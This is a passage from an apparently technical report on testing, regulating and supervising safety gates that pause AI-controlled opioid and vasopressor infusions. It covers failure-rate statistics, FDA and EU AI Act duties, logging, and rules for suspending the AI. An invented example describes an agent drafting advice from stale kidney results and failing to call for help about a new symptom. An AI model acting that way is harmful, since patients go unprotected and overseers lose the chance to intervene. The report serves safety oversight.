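(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So the data are consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 100 patient-days. Dividing 3 by the number of patient-days gives nearly the same answer. On a 20-bed unit, a rate of 1 in 100 would mean a harmful failure every five days on average.

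| Patient-days without a harmful failure | 95% upper bound | Time on a full 20-bed unit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |

A single failure in the 300 days would raise the bound to about 1 in 64.

The calculation assumes that the days are independent, which they often aren't. If the 300 days come from 30 patients treated for ten days each, and each patient has the same outcome every day, the hospital effectively has 30 observations. The upper bound is then about one patient in ten. Mirto and colleagues give a similar example of a hypothetical AI agent with two unsafe actions out of 25. The usual formula gives a range of 2% to 25% for the true rate, but even that is too narrow if the actions come from one session and influence each other.

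Days without a dangerous change also provide little evidence that a gate would catch one. If a dangerous change occurred on only 15 of the 300 days and the gate caught all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. A hospital would need years to collect enough natural emergencies, so the deliberate faults are an essential part of the testing. The team can create 300 lost messages in an afternoon, but those tests won't show what else might go wrong.

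### What a test report should contain

The vasopressor review proposes a 12-item minimum checklist for studies of automatic blood-pressure control. It needs little change to suit a gate for opioids:

| Checklist item | What to report for the opioid gate |
|---|---|
| Clinical context | Ward, patients, drug, and whether the gate advises or acts |
| Monitoring input | Model of each sensor and how often it gives a reading |
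| Signal quality | Filters, missing-data rules, and delay from measurement to command |
| Control algorithm | Triggers, expiry calculation and dose limits |
| Device integration | Pump model and how it confirms a command |
| Safety and override | Fallbacks, alarm priorities and who may override |
| Human factors | Training, workload and reasons for overrides |
| Performance | The measures defined above |
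| Failures | Type, frequency, duration, how staff found them, and recovery time |
| Outcomes and harm | Naloxone use, untreated pain, transfers and deaths |
| Study design | Comparison group, changes to the plan and missing data |
| Reproducibility | Software versions and every setting used |

The item on failures deserves the most attention, because the review finds that studies report failures less fully than benefits. The checklist was written for controllers, so it has no item on what the original approval relied on. A report on a gate should therefore also list the facts in each permission and give the results when the team changed each fact in turn.

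Research on AI agents has neglected this area. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers and found that 105 were mainly about how agents behave, while only 14 were mainly about whether a decision stays valid over time. They gave each paper one main category, so some relevant work will be counted under other categories.

In an invented example, an agent that supports patients after surgery drafts advice about a medicine using kidney results that are 105 minutes old. The hospital's limit is 60 minutes, so the system blocks the advice until fresh results arrive. Without the block, the agent would have gone on to dismiss a new symptom as routine and would not have called anyone. Each component could still have passed its own tests. Fresh results would not have fixed the failure to call for help, so a gate that checks only the age of data would miss it.

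Mirto and colleagues say that 60 minutes is an example, not a recommendation. In the running case, a 60-minute limit would have blocked the infusion at 08:00, because staff had taken the blood 90 minutes earlier, at 06:30. The same limit would be far too long for a breathing rate, so each measurement needs its own limit, as in the earlier table of data checks.

### When US law treats the gate as a medical device

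US law exempts some software for clinicians from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a bedside monitor.
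2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

A gate that pauses an opioid when breathing slows fails at least two of these conditions. Continuous readings count as a pattern under the first, and pausing a pump isn't a recommendation. The FDA would therefore probably regard the gate as a device.

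A version that only tells the doctor about the doubled creatinine is harder to classify. The FDA counts a single laboratory result as medical information and repeated glucose-sensor readings as a pattern, and it acknowledges a continuum between them. Two creatinine results on the same day fall somewhere on that continuum.

The answer is even less certain for urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the FDA now deals with time-critical decisions under the fourth condition but hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review notes that at least one passage still places them under the third. In one of the FDA's examples, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it does intend to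 if the software predicts problems in the next 24 hours. An opioid warning about the next few hours looks closer to the 24-hour prediction.

If the gate adjusts treatment using a sensor, the FDA's closed-loop guidance applies to the device's manufacturer. The guidance mentions supervisory layers that decide when a device should change modes, which is close to what a gate does. It isn't binding. It leaves the design of clinical studies to discussions with the agency and doesn't specify how many patient-days are enough. Under the guidance, makers of machine-learned controllers should describe the training data and show that they represent the intended patients. The quality rules behind the guidance are binding, and since 2 February 2026 they have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485.

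State permission doesn't settle these federal questions, as the legal dispute over Utah's pilot shows.

### Standards for controllers and alarms

The FDA refers manufacturers to two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for much of the technical detail. IEC 60601-1-10, which covers closed-loop controllers, includes requirements for manufacturers to specify how quickly a controller responds, how far it overshoots and how long it takes to settle. It also covers fallback modes and the logging of the controller's variables. IEC 60601-1-8, which covers alarms, treats any alert that serves to control a risk as an alarm condition, so the creatinine message needs alarm testing even if the designer calls it a notification.

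The clauses the FDA cites concern how a device behaves and fails. They would help a team test whether the pump drops to 3 mg an hour when it should. They don't cover whether the patient should still be receiving the opioid, so the hazard analysis has to add that.

### The EU's oversight duties

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it in a safe state. An AI system is high-risk if, for example, it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

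Article 26 requires the hospital, as the system's user, to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. Mirto and colleagues point out that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation already imposes binding duties to document devices and monitor them after sale.

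The Act leaves unclear how some of its terms apply to a gate. A "safe state" is easy to define for a chatbot, but for noradrenaline it can't simply mean stopping the drug. A gate that applies only fixed, human-written rules may not count as an AI system. The duties would then apply to the system that adjusts the dose, and the gate would be one way the hospital meets them.

### Who answers for the gate after purchase

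The FDA addresses its closed-loop guidance to manufacturers, so a US hospital has to work out its own role. A sensible division of responsibility would make the manufacturer responsible for design faults and for checking that changes to other companies' parts don't break the system. The hospital would be responsible for the limits it sets, the links to its own laboratory and the number of staff who can answer an alarm. The approving doctor would remain responsible for the choice of treatment.

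With three parties involved, each may assume that another is monitoring the gate. The hospital should therefore name one senior clinician who is responsible for it and can suspend it without asking the purchasing department. That clinician needs a deputy at night.

An investigator has to be able to reconstruct what happened from the log. The FDA recommends recording the system's variables, every change of mode, each clinician's intervention and every entry on the screen. A gate should also log each permission, the values and sampling times behind each re-check, the messages it sent and whether anyone answered them. If staff change the dose by hand while the automation is off, they should enter the change before restarting it, or the gate will start with the wrong total. Six months of logs may be enough for an infusion but is short for tablets, because it barely covers two 90-day supplies.

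The hospital should agree before launch on what will suspend the gate, since it is harder to agree after an accident. With invented thresholds, the rules could look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient is harmed by an event the gate should have caught | Suspend at once on every ward |
| The gate acts on another patient's data | Suspend at once on every ward |
| Someone installs an untested version of the gate or AI system | Return to the tested version or to manual control |
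| The maker recalls the pump or a sensor | Suspend on wards that use it until someone has assessed the fault |
| Staff answer more than 1 in 20 urgent alerts late in a week | Stop new automatic infusions on that ward |
| Overrides double within a month | Review the cases within a week |

The first two rows call for action after a single event, before any rate builds up. Mirto and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. They call for immediate action after a single breach of a hard limit, but treat a rising rate as a reason to investigate and test again.

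The AI system must not dose patients while the gate is suspended, so it should lose control of the infusions at the moment of suspension. The pumps should keep their hard limits and hold each patient's last safe rate until a nurse takes over. If 30 infusions are running, nurses will have to visit 30 patients, some of them on noradrenaline. The hospital should rehearse this handover on a night shift before launch and time how long it takes to reach the last bed.
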